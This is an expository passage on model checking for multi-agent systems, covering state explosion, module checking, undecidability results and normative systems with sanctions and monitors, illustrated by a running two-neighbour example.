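Searching the product takes time proportional to its size, but the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. *Module Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1996) gives the total time as the size of the model times 2 to the power of the formula's length. For a model with a million states and steps in total and a formula of length 10, the bounds are about ten million operations for CTL and a billion for LTL. In practice the difference is often much smaller, because the formulas people check tend to be short and produce small automata. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and CTL\*, which allows any LTL formula after a path operator, so an algorithm needs only polynomial memory but probably more than polynomial time. Checking logics for norms or mental states, or whole agent programs, requires further computation.

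### State explosion

These bounds depend on the number of joint states and steps in the model, but a modeller describes each agent separately. Ten agents with ten local states each can have up to 10^10 joint states. Listing them all at five bytes each, about the minimum for a plain list, would take 50 gigabytes, and an eleventh agent could raise that to 500. If ten members of uHelp each kept a balance between −3 and 3 with every other member, their 45 balances would have about 10^38 possible combinations. CTL's advantage over LTL also shrinks when the model is measured by its separate agents. Kupferman and Vardi note that checking either logic takes polynomial space in the size of a concurrent program's components.

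The order of events adds to the difficulty. Two agents that each carry out ten steps independently can interleave them in 184,756 ways, the number of ways to choose which ten of the twenty steps belong to the first agent. A tester would need that many runs to try every order. A model checker has less work to do because different orders often lead to the same state, and there are only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of how far each agent has got. With ten such agents, however, there are 11^10 combinations, or about 26 billion.

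This growth is the state explosion problem. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, credits techniques for countering the problem with making model checking usable on complex systems. In 1986, Clarke and his co-authors recommended their method for systems of at most a few thousand states. Ten years later, Kupferman and Vardi referred to tools that handled more than 10^120 states. No computer can list that many states, so the tools had to avoid listing them.

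**Symbolic representation** describes a set of states by a formula and computes each backward round on that formula. The usual data structure is the binary decision diagram, a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and stores identical parts only once. Suppose each of 100 agents is either waiting or not. The set of states in which an even number are waiting has 2^99 members, but its diagram needs only 199 test nodes, because it only has to record whether the count so far is even or odd after each agent. The answer is still exact, but the modeller can no longer predict how much memory the check will need, because some sets have no small diagram and others have one only if the variables are tested in the right order.

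**Partial-order reduction** skips orders that make no difference. If two steps lead to the same state in either order, and neither prevents the other, the checker can often explore one order and ignore the other. For the two agents with ten steps each, it could run all of one agent's steps before starting the other's and visit 21 states instead of 121. The property must not depend on the skipped states, so the method usually excludes formulas about the next state. It also saves little when agents constantly affect one another. It would save nothing with Ana and Ben, because whoever asks first prevents the other from asking until there has been a reply.

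**Abstraction** merges states and keeps every step that any of the merged states could take. The result is an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the original can do and possibly more. If we ignore d, the 19 states become three: idle, Ana waiting and Ben waiting. These three states are enough to prove that the neighbours never wait for each other at the same time, and the proof carries over to the original because the abstraction keeps all of the original's paths. However, a property that fails in the abstraction may still hold in the original. In the three-state abstraction, Ana can ask and Ben can help four times in a row from the start, which would take the balance to 4. In the original, Ana may not ask the fourth time. A checker therefore has to replay each counterexample on the original model and, if the original doesn't allow it, restore some of the missing detail. An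 over-approximation also can't prove that something is possible, because the path that makes it possible may be one of the extra ones.

**Bounded checking** looks only for counterexamples of up to k steps. The program writes "there is a path of at most k steps that violates the property" as a large logical formula and gives it to a solver, which either finds such a path or shows that there is none. For the balance property, the search first finds the violation when k is 4. A search that finds nothing proves only that any violation takes more than k steps, unless k steps are enough to reach every state. In the neighbours' model, 7 steps are enough, because the most distant states are Ben waiting at 3 and Ana waiting at −3. In a large system, finding such a bound can be as hard as the original problem.

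### Properties that must hold in every environment

So far the whole model has belonged to one system, but often the designer controls only some of the agents, and the rest form the environment. Kupferman and Vardi illustrate this with two drinks machines that boil water and then serve coffee or tea. The first machine chooses the drink itself, while the second lets the customer choose. Both have the same transition system, so an ordinary model checker reports for both that it always remains possible to get tea. This is wrong for the second machine if every customer in the queue dislikes tea.

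Their remedy, module checking, divides the states into system states and environment states. In an environment state, the environment may remove any outgoing steps as long as it leaves at least one, and the steps it removes may differ each time the system returns there. Each pattern of removals is one possible environment, and the property must be true in all of them.

When the environment removes steps from a model, it only removes paths, so a property that holds on all paths of the full model also holds in every restricted model. LTL properties, and CTL properties that use only "on all paths", therefore need no new algorithm. Possibility properties do need one, because the environment can remove the path that made them true.

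Suppose that Ben controls his replies to Ana, and the designer controls everything else. This assumption favours the designer, who even decides when Ben asks. To check that d = 2 can be reached in every environment, Kupferman and Vardi change the backward search. A system state still enters the set if one of its steps leads into the set, but an environment state enters only if all of its steps do. The search starts with the three states at d = 2. Ben waiting at 3 enters, because Ana's help leads to idle at 2, and then idle at 3 enters. Ana waiting at 1 does not enter, because Ben may refuse and leave the pair at 1. The search stops with 5 of the 19 states. The start is not among them, because Ben can keep d from ever reaching 2 by always refusing.

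But in another environment Ben helps every time, and d reaches 2. Under module checking, "d = 2 can be reached" and "d never reaches 2" are therefore both false, although each is the negation of the other. Under ordinary model checking, exactly one of them would be true. A designer who gets a negative answer from module checking learns only that the property fails in at least one environment.

The modified search takes linear time, as does the check that something always remains possible. For CTL as a whole, module checking is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. For CTL\*, it takes doubly exponential time. Kupferman and Vardi consider these worst cases less bad than they sound, because the two possibility forms are by far the most popular CTL properties that go beyond "on all paths". For a fixed formula, the time is also polynomial in the size of the model.

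Requiring a property to hold in every environment can be too strict. In *Module Checking Revisited* (1997), Kupferman and Vardi consider a sandwich machine in a vegetarian village, where the designer knows something about the customers' choices. The check can then cover only the environments that satisfy a stated assumption. If we assume that Ben never rules out helping when Ana asks, she can always still get help, but it isn't inevitable. Kupferman and Vardi also consider customers who cannot see whether the ham is fresh, and so must make the same choice either way. This leaves fewer environments to check but makes the check harder, because choices in distant parts of the system have to agree. For CTL, the time becomes exponential in the size of the model as well as the formula.

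Later work extended module checking to groups of agents with conflicting aims, using a logic called ATL\*, which describes what a team can bring about. *Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020) points out that the environment's strategy is irrevocable in module checking, so once the environment has removed some behaviour, every part of the formula is evaluated without it. In ordinary ATL\* checking, a nested claim about what a team can achieve is evaluated afresh on the full model.

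### What no algorithm can decide

All the methods above finish on a finite model, given enough time and memory. With infinitely many states, the backward search may run for ever, and for some kinds of model no other method can always give an answer either. A process calculus can describe counters with no upper limit. Minsky showed in the 1960s that a two-counter machine, a program with two such counters that can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero, can carry out any computation. If an algorithm could decide, for every process, whether it can reach a given state, we could use it to decide whether any program halts, by writing the program as a two-counter machine and checking whether it reaches its final instruction. Turing had proved that no algorithm can decide halting for all programs, so none can decide reachability for all processes.

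Whether reachability is decidable can depend on whether the counters can be tested for zero. The process `Cnt = up.(Cnt | down.0)` can count without limit, but it has no action that is available only at zero. Systems of counters without a zero test correspond to Petri nets, for which reachability is decidable, though deciding it can take an extremely large amount of computation. Reachability is also decidable for a single counter with a zero test. If Ana and Ben dropped the limits of −3 and 3 on their one balance, an algorithm could still decide whether d = 2 can be reached. For an app with two unlimited balances and rules that depend on whether each is zero, reachability could in general be undecidable.

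The other negative result applies to finite models. ATL, the simpler relative of ATL\*, has formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, meaning that team A has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. Under imperfect information, an agent cannot tell some states apart. Under perfect recall, its choice may depend on everything it has observed, but it must choose the same action after two histories that look the same to it. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proves that no algorithm can evaluate all ATL formulas under these two assumptions. Other researchers had for years cited the result from a personal communication.

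Any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be turned into a game with three agents and finitely many states. Agents 1 and 2 must keep the game out of an error state, while agent 3 chooses between branches. The branches at a given depth represent the cells of the machine's tape at a given moment. Either agent 1 or agent 2 cannot tell the branches for two neighbouring cells apart and must take the same action in both, which carries information from one cell to the next. Any action that doesn't fit the machine's rules leads to the error state, so agents 1 and 2 can avoid it for ever exactly when the machine never halts. Although the game is finite, a strategy may depend on histories of any length.

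Neither result prevents us from predicting what Ana and Ben will do in the 19-state model. "Undecidable" means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every input, but there may be one for a restricted class of inputs. We can make the processes finite by limiting the counters, and we can restrict the strategies by limiting memory. If Ben's reply depends only on the present state, he chooses between two replies in each of the six states where Ana is waiting, so a program can check all 2^6 = 64 strategies one by one. If he cannot see d, only two strategies remain.

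Restricting what each agent observes can also make the problem decidable. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove this for some classes of games, including those with hierarchical observation, where one can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as the next. The game built by Dima and Ţiplea is not hierarchical, because agents 1 and 2 each observe something the other does not.

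ATL model checking determines whether agents have some strategy, out of infinitely many, to guarantee a property, which is different from predicting what they will do. If the modeller already knows the rule by which each agent chooses, and the rule needs only a limited memory, the modeller can add that memory to the state and check the resulting finite system with the ordinary CTL or LTL algorithms.

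## Norms that remove transitions

The simplest formal reading of a norm is a set of forbidden transitions. The modeller starts with a transition system that contains everything the agents can do, then deletes the forbidden transitions to find out what happens if everyone obeys. Every state must keep at least one outgoing transition, so that an agent always has a legal way to continue. The result is an ordinary transition system, so the CTL and LTL algorithms can check it.

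### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz developed this idea for mobile robots in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). Researchers at Stanford planned to put about a hundred robots in one building, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for all of them, and if robots had to negotiate whenever two of them met, they might spend most of their time negotiating. But if every programmer can rely on every robot keeping to the right, the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

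Laws that prevent collisions differ in how much they lengthen robots' trips. On an n by n grid, robots that cannot see one another can all follow one fixed route through every square, but a robot may then need about n² steps to reach a neighbouring square. Shoham and Tennenholtz devised a law with one-way streets and priority rules at junctions for robots that can see one square around them. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that takes n steps on an empty grid takes about 3n under this law, and programmers can still plan their robots' routes.

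A law has to leave the agents able to do their work, since forbidding all movement would also prevent collisions. The designer chooses focal states, such as a robot being at a place where it may have a task. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that will take it from one to the other whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law makes the other agents easier to predict but leaves each agent fewer actions for its own plans.

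Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A proposed law can be checked quickly, but every known method for finding one can take exponential time. Their proof reduces satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula is satisfied, to the problem of finding a law. Each clause becomes a state, which an agent can leave by an action that represents one of the clause's variables being true or false. The action works only if the law forbids the opposite action, so a law that lets the agent pass every clause gives a consistent choice of values.

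The search takes polynomial time for agents with few relevant transitions in each state if three more conditions hold: the number of focal states is fixed, the plans between them are short, and each plan always passes through the same states. Dropping any of the three makes the problem NP-complete again. The designer needs to find the law only once, before the agents start, so a long search may be acceptable.

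### Normative Temporal Logic

A useful law guarantees that agents can get from one focal state to another. The balance property for Ana and Ben instead requires d to stay between −1 and 1, which temporal logic can express. In *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) built norms into a temporal logic, which they called Normative Temporal Logic (NTL).

An NTL model is a transition system in which every state has at least one exit, and a normative system η is a set of forbidden transitions as described above. A path conforms to η if it contains no step from η. NTL takes CTL and replaces its two path operators:

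- O_η ψ, "ψ is obligatory under η", is true of a state if ψ holds on every path from it that conforms to η.
- P_η ψ, "ψ is permissible under η", is true of a state if ψ holds on at least one path from it that conforms to η.

Here ψ is a temporal claim that CTL allows, such as "always φ" or "eventually φ". If η is empty, every path conforms, so O becomes "on all paths" and P becomes "on some path". CTL is therefore the part of NTL that mentions only the empty norm. If a formula mentions a single norm, one can also delete the forbidden steps and check the corresponding CTL formula on the steps that remain. NTL is more useful when a formula mentions several norms, for example to state that a property is obligatory under one norm but not another.

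Because every state keeps at least one outgoing transition, there is always a conforming path, and whatever is obligatory is also permissible. But what is obligatory need not happen, since the agents may take a forbidden step. Unlike in ordinary speech, a property also counts as obligatory if it would hold without the norm. In the 19-state model, it is obligatory under every norm that d never goes above 3, because d cannot go above 3 anyway. To find out whether a norm is responsible for a property, one has to check that the property fails without it.

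There are four model-checking problems, because the model may be listed state by state or described compactly, and the norms named in the formula may be known or may have to be found.

| | Norms known | Norms to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Model listed state by state | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Model given as a compact description | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-hard |

When the model lists every state and the norms are known, the checker deletes the steps that each operator forbids and labels the states as it would for CTL. If the norms are unknown, a program can guess a set of forbidden steps and check it, so the problem is in the same complexity class as finding a useful law. A compact description may represent exponentially many states, so even with known norms the problem is as hard as checking CTL on a system described by its components. Finding a norm for such a system is harder still,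 because the norm may contain exponentially many steps.

These are worst cases, and there was little practical experience to compare with them in 2013. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) surveyed the tools for verifying norms, which developers had tried only on small case studies.

### Two norms for Ana and Ben

Suppose an asking norm forbids a neighbour from asking for help if they have received help one more time than they have given it. This norm forbids two of the 36 steps, "Ana asks" at d = 1 and "Ben asks" at d = −1. The idle state at each of these values still has an exit, because the other neighbour may ask.

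The asking norm reduces the reachable states from 19 to 7. The neighbours can be idle at −1, 0 or 1, Ana can be waiting at −1 or 0, and Ben can be waiting at 0 or 1. The balance never leaves the range from −1 to 1, so the balance property, which fails without the norm, is obligatory under it.

The response property, which requires that every request is eventually followed by help, still fails because requests and refusals can repeat forever at d = 0 without breaking the norm. A no-refusal norm, which forbids all 12 refusals, removes this loop. With both norms in force, the same 7 states remain, with only 8 steps between them, and helping is the only exit from each waiting state. The response property then holds if the system takes a step whenever it can (progress), without assuming strong fairness.

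But assuming progress can lead to false predictions once norms have removed some of the transitions out of a state. At d = 1, Ana is forbidden to ask, so the only step left is for Ben to ask. The model then predicts that Ben will ask, that Ana will help him, and that she will be free to ask again. In reality, Ben may need nothing for a year, and no norm obliges him to ask. A modeller can avoid this false prediction by adding to each idle state a step in which nobody asks, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz allow for an action that does nothing. With that step added, the two norms still guarantee the balance and response properties, but Ana may have to wait for ever before she can ask again.

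### When only some agents comply

Deleting a forbidden step means assuming that nobody takes it. Software can sometimes ensure this. In ISLANDER, a design tool in the survey by Alechina and colleagues, agents can never violate a norm. Designers call this regimentation. The uHelp app could likewise disable Ana's request button at d = 1. But the app could not make Ben carry chairs to her party, so the no-refusal norm depends on his cooperation.

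Tennenholtz (1998) points out that the theory of social laws assumes that agents obey, and that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. *Formal Frameworks for Verifying Normative Multi-agent Systems* deals with agents whose inner workings are unknown, so nobody can assume they know the norms. Agents may also break a norm by accident, for instance because they never received the message announcing it.

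If only Ana obeys the asking norm, d cannot rise above 1, because it rises only when she asks and Ben helps. Her obedience keeps Ben from giving too much, but it doesn't protect her, because Ben can keep asking and d can fall to −3. There are now 13 reachable states, and the balance property fails.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, developed a general way to study partial compliance. They label every transition with the agent that causes it. For a set C of agents, they delete only the forbidden transitions caused by members of C, then check whether the property holds in the remaining system. C is sufficient if the property holds whenever at least the members of C comply. C is necessary if the property holds only when all members of C comply. For the asking norm and the balance property, the only sufficient set is Ana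 and Ben together, and both are necessary.

The main example has four people, a to d, who share a printer, two scanners and three computers. Person a needs the printer and a computer, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a computer, and d only a scanner. The norm requires anyone who holds everything they need to release it at their next turn, and the aim is that everybody keeps getting what they need. Achieving this requires both a and b to comply, because either could otherwise keep the only printer for ever. Their compliance is not sufficient, because c and d could keep both scanners, but it becomes sufficient if c or d also complies.

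The definition of sufficiency also requires the property to hold when agents outside C comply. As in module checking, removing further steps can make a possibility false, but it can't make a property about all paths false. In the printer example, if only b complies, it is possible that b never gets what it needs, but this becomes impossible if a and c comply too. For properties about all paths, it is therefore enough to check once with only C complying, which takes polynomial time. In general, testing whether C is sufficient is co-NP-complete, because there may be exponentially many larger sets to consider. Testing whether C is necessary is also co-NP-complete.

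The resilience of a norm is the largest number k such that the property still holds when any k or fewer agents don't comply. In the printer example it is 0, because the property fails if a defects, even though it holds if only c or only d defects. If a leaves the office, compliance by any two of the other three is sufficient, so the resilience rises to 1. A logical condition can give more detail than a single number by specifying exactly which sets of agents are sufficient. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that won't overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works.

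A designer who knows which agents are reliable can look for a norm that works as long as those agents comply. This is harder than testing a given norm, because the designer has to find a norm and then show that it still works for every larger set of compliant agents. The problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists generally believe is harder than NP.

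The balance between Ana and Ben becomes more robust if the norm also forbids helping a neighbour who is one help ahead. If only Ana complies, she doesn't ask at d = 1 and doesn't help Ben at d = −1, so no step can take d out of the range, whatever Ben does. The same is true if only Ben complies. Each of them is therefore sufficient alone and neither is necessary, so the resilience rises from 0 to 1.

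This stronger norm conflicts with the no-refusal norm. If Ana asks at d = 1 despite being ahead, Ben is not allowed to help or refuse, so there is no legal transition out of that state. The designer can resolve the conflict by letting each neighbour refuse someone who is one help ahead. The balance and response properties then hold if both neighbours comply. If only one complies, the balance property still holds, but a request may go unanswered for ever.

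All these tests assume that each agent either always complies or never does, but a real neighbour may lapse once. Because an NTL formula can mention several norms, it can express recovery from a lapse: "whatever has happened, if both obey from now on, the balance will eventually return to the range from −1 to 1". This is false under the original asking norm and the no-refusal norm. If a lapse has taken d to 2, the asking norm no longer applies to Ana, because it covers only someone exactly one ahead. She may ask again, which takes d to 3. Ben's next request brings it back to 2, and the cycle can continue forever. If the asking norm instead covers anyone at least one ahead, only Ben may ask when d is 2 or 3, and Ana has to help him, so the balance returns to the range.

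This wider norm forbids four requests where the original forbids two, but the extra prohibitions make no difference if every agent complies. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) recommends useful laws with as few constraints as possible, because they leave agents the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change. The narrower norm would look better if we considered only full compliance, because its weakness appears only after an agent has broken it.

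### Norms with a memory

A fixed norm forbids the same steps whenever the system returns to the same state. If it permits Ana to ask and Ben to refuse at some reachable balance, it permits them to do so there for ever. A fixed norm therefore secures the response property only if it forbids every refusal the neighbours could otherwise reach.

*Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) removes this limitation by giving the norm its own state. A dynamic normative system has a set of normative states, a rule that determines which joint actions are forbidden in each pair of system state and normative state, and a rule that updates the normative state as the system moves. The checker works on these pairs, much as LTL checking pairs a model with an automaton.

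For the neighbours, a norm could forbid refusing the same person twice in a row. Tracking whether each neighbour's last request was refused takes four normative states, so there are at most 19 × 4 = 76 pairs. Under this norm, Ben may refuse Ana once but has to help when she next asks. The response property holds in the model because Ana is certain to ask again. Until she does, Ben has to be the one asking, and since Ana may not refuse him twice in a row, d falls until only she may ask. If the model also had a step in which nobody asks, Ana might give up after one refusal, and the property would fail.

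Huang and colleagues prove that some aims are impossible without such memory. In their simplest case, one producer can serve one customer per round, and two customers both want the product. If a fixed norm forbids serving one of the customers, that customer never gets the product. If it forbids neither, the producer may choose the same customer every time. A norm that alternates between the customers or keeps a queue ensures that both get served.

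This extra power makes norms harder to find. Deciding whether a dynamic norm can secure a given CTL property is EXPTIME-complete, whereas Huang and colleagues report that the problem is NP-complete for fixed norms. The search is still bounded, because if any dynamic norm works, one with at most exponentially many normative states also works.

A newcomer who doesn't know the current normative state may also have trouble obeying the norms. Huang and colleagues assume that the newcomer knows a list of possible norms, one of which is in force, and sees only part of what happens. Deciding whether it will identify the norm however it behaves takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it could do so by choosing its actions well is PSPACE-complete. In a market with one producer, for example, taking turns and keeping a queue can look the same to a new customer. If the customer can cancel a request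 and make it again, the order in which the producer serves others may reveal which norm applies.

### Revising a norm

A dynamic norm changes according to a plan the designer made in advance. Designers may also discover at runtime that they chose the wrong norm. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, classify possible replacements by comparing the paths that violate the old and new norms. In a relaxation, the paths that violate the new norm are a proper subset of those that violate the old one. In a strengthening, they are a proper superset. Any other replacement is an alteration.

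One of their examples is a road 10 km long with a speed limit of 15 km/h, where the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so drivers who obey the norm exceed the designer's maximum. Raising the limit to 20 km/h relaxes the norm and cuts the trip to 30 minutes. Applying the old limit only in heavy traffic, or only on the first half of the road, would also relax the norm.

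With this classification, the designer can sometimes skip a new check. A property about all paths that holds under the old norm still holds after the norm is strengthened, and a possibility, such as "Ana can still get help", still holds after the norm is relaxed. All other cases, including any alteration, need a new check.

Norms should be compared by the paths they allow, not by the individual steps they forbid. Suppose the asking norm is changed so that neither Ana nor Ben may ask when two ahead. The old and new norms forbid entirely different steps, but the change is a relaxation because nobody can get two ahead from the start without first asking while one ahead, which the old norm forbids. The number of reachable states rises from 7 to 13, and the balance property fails.

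Dell'Anna and colleagues present their work as preliminary and give no algorithm or complexity result for choosing a revision. If the model is finite and the new norm is known, the designer can check it with the ordinary methods, but must start from the state the system has reached. If d is already 2 when Ana and Ben adopt the asking norm, a proof that starts from d = 0 no longer applies.

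## Norms that agents can break

If a norm is modelled by deleting transitions, the model predicts what happens if everyone obeys. The tests for partial compliance let some agents disobey, but without penalty. To penalise Ben for refusing Ana, the modeller has to keep the refusal in the model and add a record that it was a violation, a monitor that detects it, a sanction that changes what happens next, and an account of how Ben responds to the threat of the sanction. The first three additions produce another transition system, which the usual algorithms can check, while the account of Ben's response is an assumption about him.

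### Gates and fines

In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues designed a small programming language for the record, the monitor and the sanction. Their example is a train station where passengers ought to buy a ticket before going onto the platform. The station could regiment this norm with gates that nobody can pass without a ticket. It could also let everyone in and fine those without a ticket, which avoids queues and leaves passengers more freedom. However, fines only work for violations the station can observe, and the language assumes the system observes every action.

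Following the philosopher John Searle, the language separates brute facts, such as being on the platform, from institutional facts, such as having committed a violation. Counts-as rules derive institutional facts from the situation, and sanction rules turn institutional facts into new brute facts. In simplified notation, the station has three rules:

```
Counts-as:  on platform, no ticket  =>  violation
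            in train, no ticket     =>  forbidden state
Sanction:   violation               =>  fined 10
```

When a passenger acts, the system updates the brute facts and applies the counts-as rules until they add nothing new. If the result includes the forbidden state, the action cannot take place. Otherwise, the system applies the sanction rules. This whole process is a single step of the transition system. A passenger who enters without a ticket therefore arrives on the platform already fined, while the system has no step in which a passenger boards without a ticket.

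Dastani and colleagues give three sample properties: entering without a ticket always leads to a fine, a passenger who buys a ticket first can enter without being fined, and nobody can enter and then board without a ticket. They prove the third from the rules. Neither entering nor boarding provides a ticket, so a passenger who did both without one would be on the train without a ticket, which the rules forbid in every state of the system.

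These properties describe the consequences of each choice, but they don't predict whether the passenger will buy a ticket. They also cover only what someone thought to check. If the passenger may act in any order, the printed program has nine reachable states, and in two of them the passenger is on the platform and in the train at the same time. The rule for entering requires only that the passenger is not already on the platform, which is also true of a passenger in the train.

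### When the monitor looks

In that program, the monitor checks the norms after every action. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) compares this schedule with three others. The comparison is based on enforcement, the property that every violation eventually leads to its sanction.

| Schedule | Does every violation lead to a sanction? |
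|---|---|
| After each action, one round of norm checks, then one round of sanctions | Usually, but a violation caused by a sanction can escape |
| After each action, checks and sanctions alternate until nothing changes | Yes, provided that the process ends |
| Norm checks after each action, sanctions at any later time | Only with a fairness assumption |
| Norm checks and sanctions both at any later time | Not if the violation ends before a check |

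The first schedule can miss violations caused by sanctions. For example, a fine for running a red light may take a driver's bank account below its permitted limit. This breaks the bank's rule, but the round of norm checks is already over, and the situation may have changed by the next round. Alternating between checks and sanctions catches the overdraft, but a badly written set of rules can then produce new violations and sanctions forever. Aştefănoaei and colleagues show how to prevent this by restricting the rules.

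The third schedule records a violation at once but leaves the sanction for later, and the transition rules do not guarantee that the sanction is ever applied. Aştefănoaei and colleagues add a weak fairness condition, under which a rule that stays applicable must eventually be applied. This guarantees the sanction under the third schedule because the record of the violation remains. Under the fourth schedule, the violation is not recorded at once, so an agent can undo it before anyone checks, as when a shop customer takes something without paying and then puts it back. The counts-as rule then no longer applies, so the path is fair although no sanction ever follows.

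Regimentation holds under all four schedules because the check for forbidden states is part of the action itself. A designer who changes when the monitor runs therefore needs to recheck the fines but not the gates.

Aştefănoaei and colleagues implemented the first schedule in Maude, a language that can execute transition rules and model-check them. Their passenger planned to enter and board without buying a ticket. With the boarding rule switched off, model checking showed that enforcement held and regimentation failed, and it returned the path on which the passenger boards. Regimentation held when the rule was switched on, but only because the passenger could take no further step after reaching the platform.

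The enforcement result is weaker than it looks because the printed formula has no "always" in front of it. The checker therefore evaluates it only at the start, when the passenger is not yet on the platform. "If the passenger is on the platform without a ticket, a fine eventually follows" is automatically true there, so the check would pass even if the program contained no fine. The formula still holds with "always" added, since the fine comes in the same step as the violation.

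### The life of a norm with a deadline

The station's rules depend only on the present state, so they cannot express an obligation to do something by a certain day. Dastani and colleagues left deadlines to future work. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) use a list from earlier research of the parts that such a norm needs. Suppose that Ben may refuse Ana at first but must help her within thirty days. This norm could have the following parts.

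| Part | For Ben |
|---|---|
| Activation | Ana asks |
| Deactivation | Ana withdraws her request |
| Fulfilment | Ben helps |
| Deadline | thirty days after the request |
| Repair | Ben helps late |
| Punishment | Ben may not ask for help for a month |

Asking triggers the norm. If Ben helps in time, he fulfils it and the norm ends. If the thirty days pass without help and Ana still wants it, he has violated the norm, and either the repair or the punishment follows.

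The repair can have a deadline too. Mellema and Dignum give the example of a plaza where littering is forbidden. Dropping rubbish violates the norm and activates a second norm, which requires the person to pick it up within a few time steps. Only someone who breaks the second norm as well has to pay a fine. Similarly, a second norm could give Ben another week before he loses the right to ask.

Some earlier logics recorded only whether a state was in violation. This makes recurring obligations, such as paying rent, difficult to handle, because a single mark cannot distinguish one missed payment from another. Mellema and Dignum label each violation with the agent, the norm, the time the obligation took effect and the time of the violation. They also distinguish violations by acting from violations by failing to act.

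The state has to include all this information. For each neighbour, it must record that there is no open request, how many of the thirty days remain for the oldest open request, or that this request is overdue, which makes 32 possibilities. With two neighbours, the 19 states could become as many as 19 × 32 × 32 = 19,456. A model of that size is still easy to check, but each further norm with a deadline multiplies the number of states again.

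### Judging a norm without looking ahead

Suppose that Ana asks Ben for help on 1 March and he does not help her in the next thirty days. Temporal logic evaluates a formula at a point in time using everything that happens later, so a reader of the log in April can tell that "Ben helps within thirty days" was already false on 1 March. But Ben had not violated anything on 1 March, and a monitor that sanctioned him then would punish him while he could still comply.

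Cranefield and Winikoff, in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*, define the fulfilment and violation of expectations so that neither depends on later states. These expectations include norms, promises and regularities that an agent has learned from experience. In their example, a customer who has placed an order should not place another until the first has been paid for. In the log, the customer orders in state 1, nothing happens in state 2, the payment comes in state 3, and the customer orders again in state 4.

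| State | Event | First expectation, judged with the whole log | Judged at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order | true | pending |
| 2 | none | true | pending |
| 3 | payment | true | fulfilled |
| 4 | order | ended | ended; a new expectation begins |

To obtain the last column, Cranefield and Winikoff cut the log off at the state in question and evaluate the formula on what is left. Ordinary temporal logic is defined on infinite paths, so they need a rule for states beyond the cut, and they adapt two from earlier work on truncated paths. Under the strong reading, every claim about a state beyond the cut counts as false, so a formula is true only if the log so far proves it. Under the weak reading, every such claim counts as true, so a formula is false only if the log so far refutes it. Negation switches between the readings: "not φ" is strongly true exactly when φ is not even weakly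 true. The definitions are then short:

- An expectation φ is fulfilled at a state if φ is strongly true of the log cut off there.
- It is violated if "not φ" is strongly true.
- Otherwise it is still pending.

In state 2, the expectation is "no order until payment". It is not strongly true, because the log contains no payment yet. It is weakly true, because the customer has not placed a second order and may still pay, so its negation is not strongly true either. The expectation is therefore pending. If the customer had placed a second order in state 3 instead of paying, no continuation could have made the formula true, so it would not have been even weakly true and the expectation would have been violated.

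A pending expectation passes to the next state in an updated form. For example, "from the next state on, no order until payment" becomes "no order until payment". If Ben eventually has to bring both chairs and tables, and he brings the chairs today, only the tables remain tomorrow. This procedure, called formula progression, comes from planning software, which uses it to track the constraints a half-finished plan still has to satisfy.

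These definitions agree with what the neighbours could learn from their six-month log. Ben can never violate "Ben eventually helps" or fulfil "Ben never refuses", but he can fulfil or violate "Ben helps within thirty days", so that norm is the easiest of the three to attach a sanction to.

Cranefield and Winikoff implemented the method by extending an existing model checker. The extended checker avoids state explosion because it reads one recorded history instead of exploring every path. It reports only what has happened so far, so it doesn't predict anything. In a predictive model, the same definitions determine, for each path, the state at which a sanction may begin.

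### Testing the rules with particular agents

Whether norms and sanctions achieve their purpose depends partly on the agents. In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer tested this on a version of a classic problem about shared resources. Agents sit at a round table with one stick between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the sticks on both sides to eat. If every agent picks up its right stick and waits for the left one, no agent ever eats.

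Under the norm, odd-numbered agents must pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. An agent that has food and holds only the wrong stick commits a violation, and the organisation takes its food away. An agent with no food that has put down both sticks counts as well behaved and gets food as a reward.

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs that can inspect the agents' beliefs as well as the organisation's facts. They reduced the number of agents at the table from five to three to save time, and tested three groups. The obedient agents follow the norm. The identical agents all start with their right stick, so agent 2 breaks the norm. The random agents take up to five actions, chosen almost at random. The results table gives each answer with the number of states the checker generated.

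| Property | Obedient | Identical | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever all agents hold their right stick, or all hold their left, at least one believes it has eaten | true (8,214) | false (432) | false (46) |
| No agent that has been punished has food | true (8,214) | true (5,622) | false (57) |
| An agent that holds only its left stick either has no food from then on or eventually gets a reward | true (9,878) | true (10,352) | true (256,049) |

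The first property fails for the identical agents because they can all pick up their right sticks and deadlock. The norm forbids this, but the sanction comes after the violation and doesn't put any stick back on the table.

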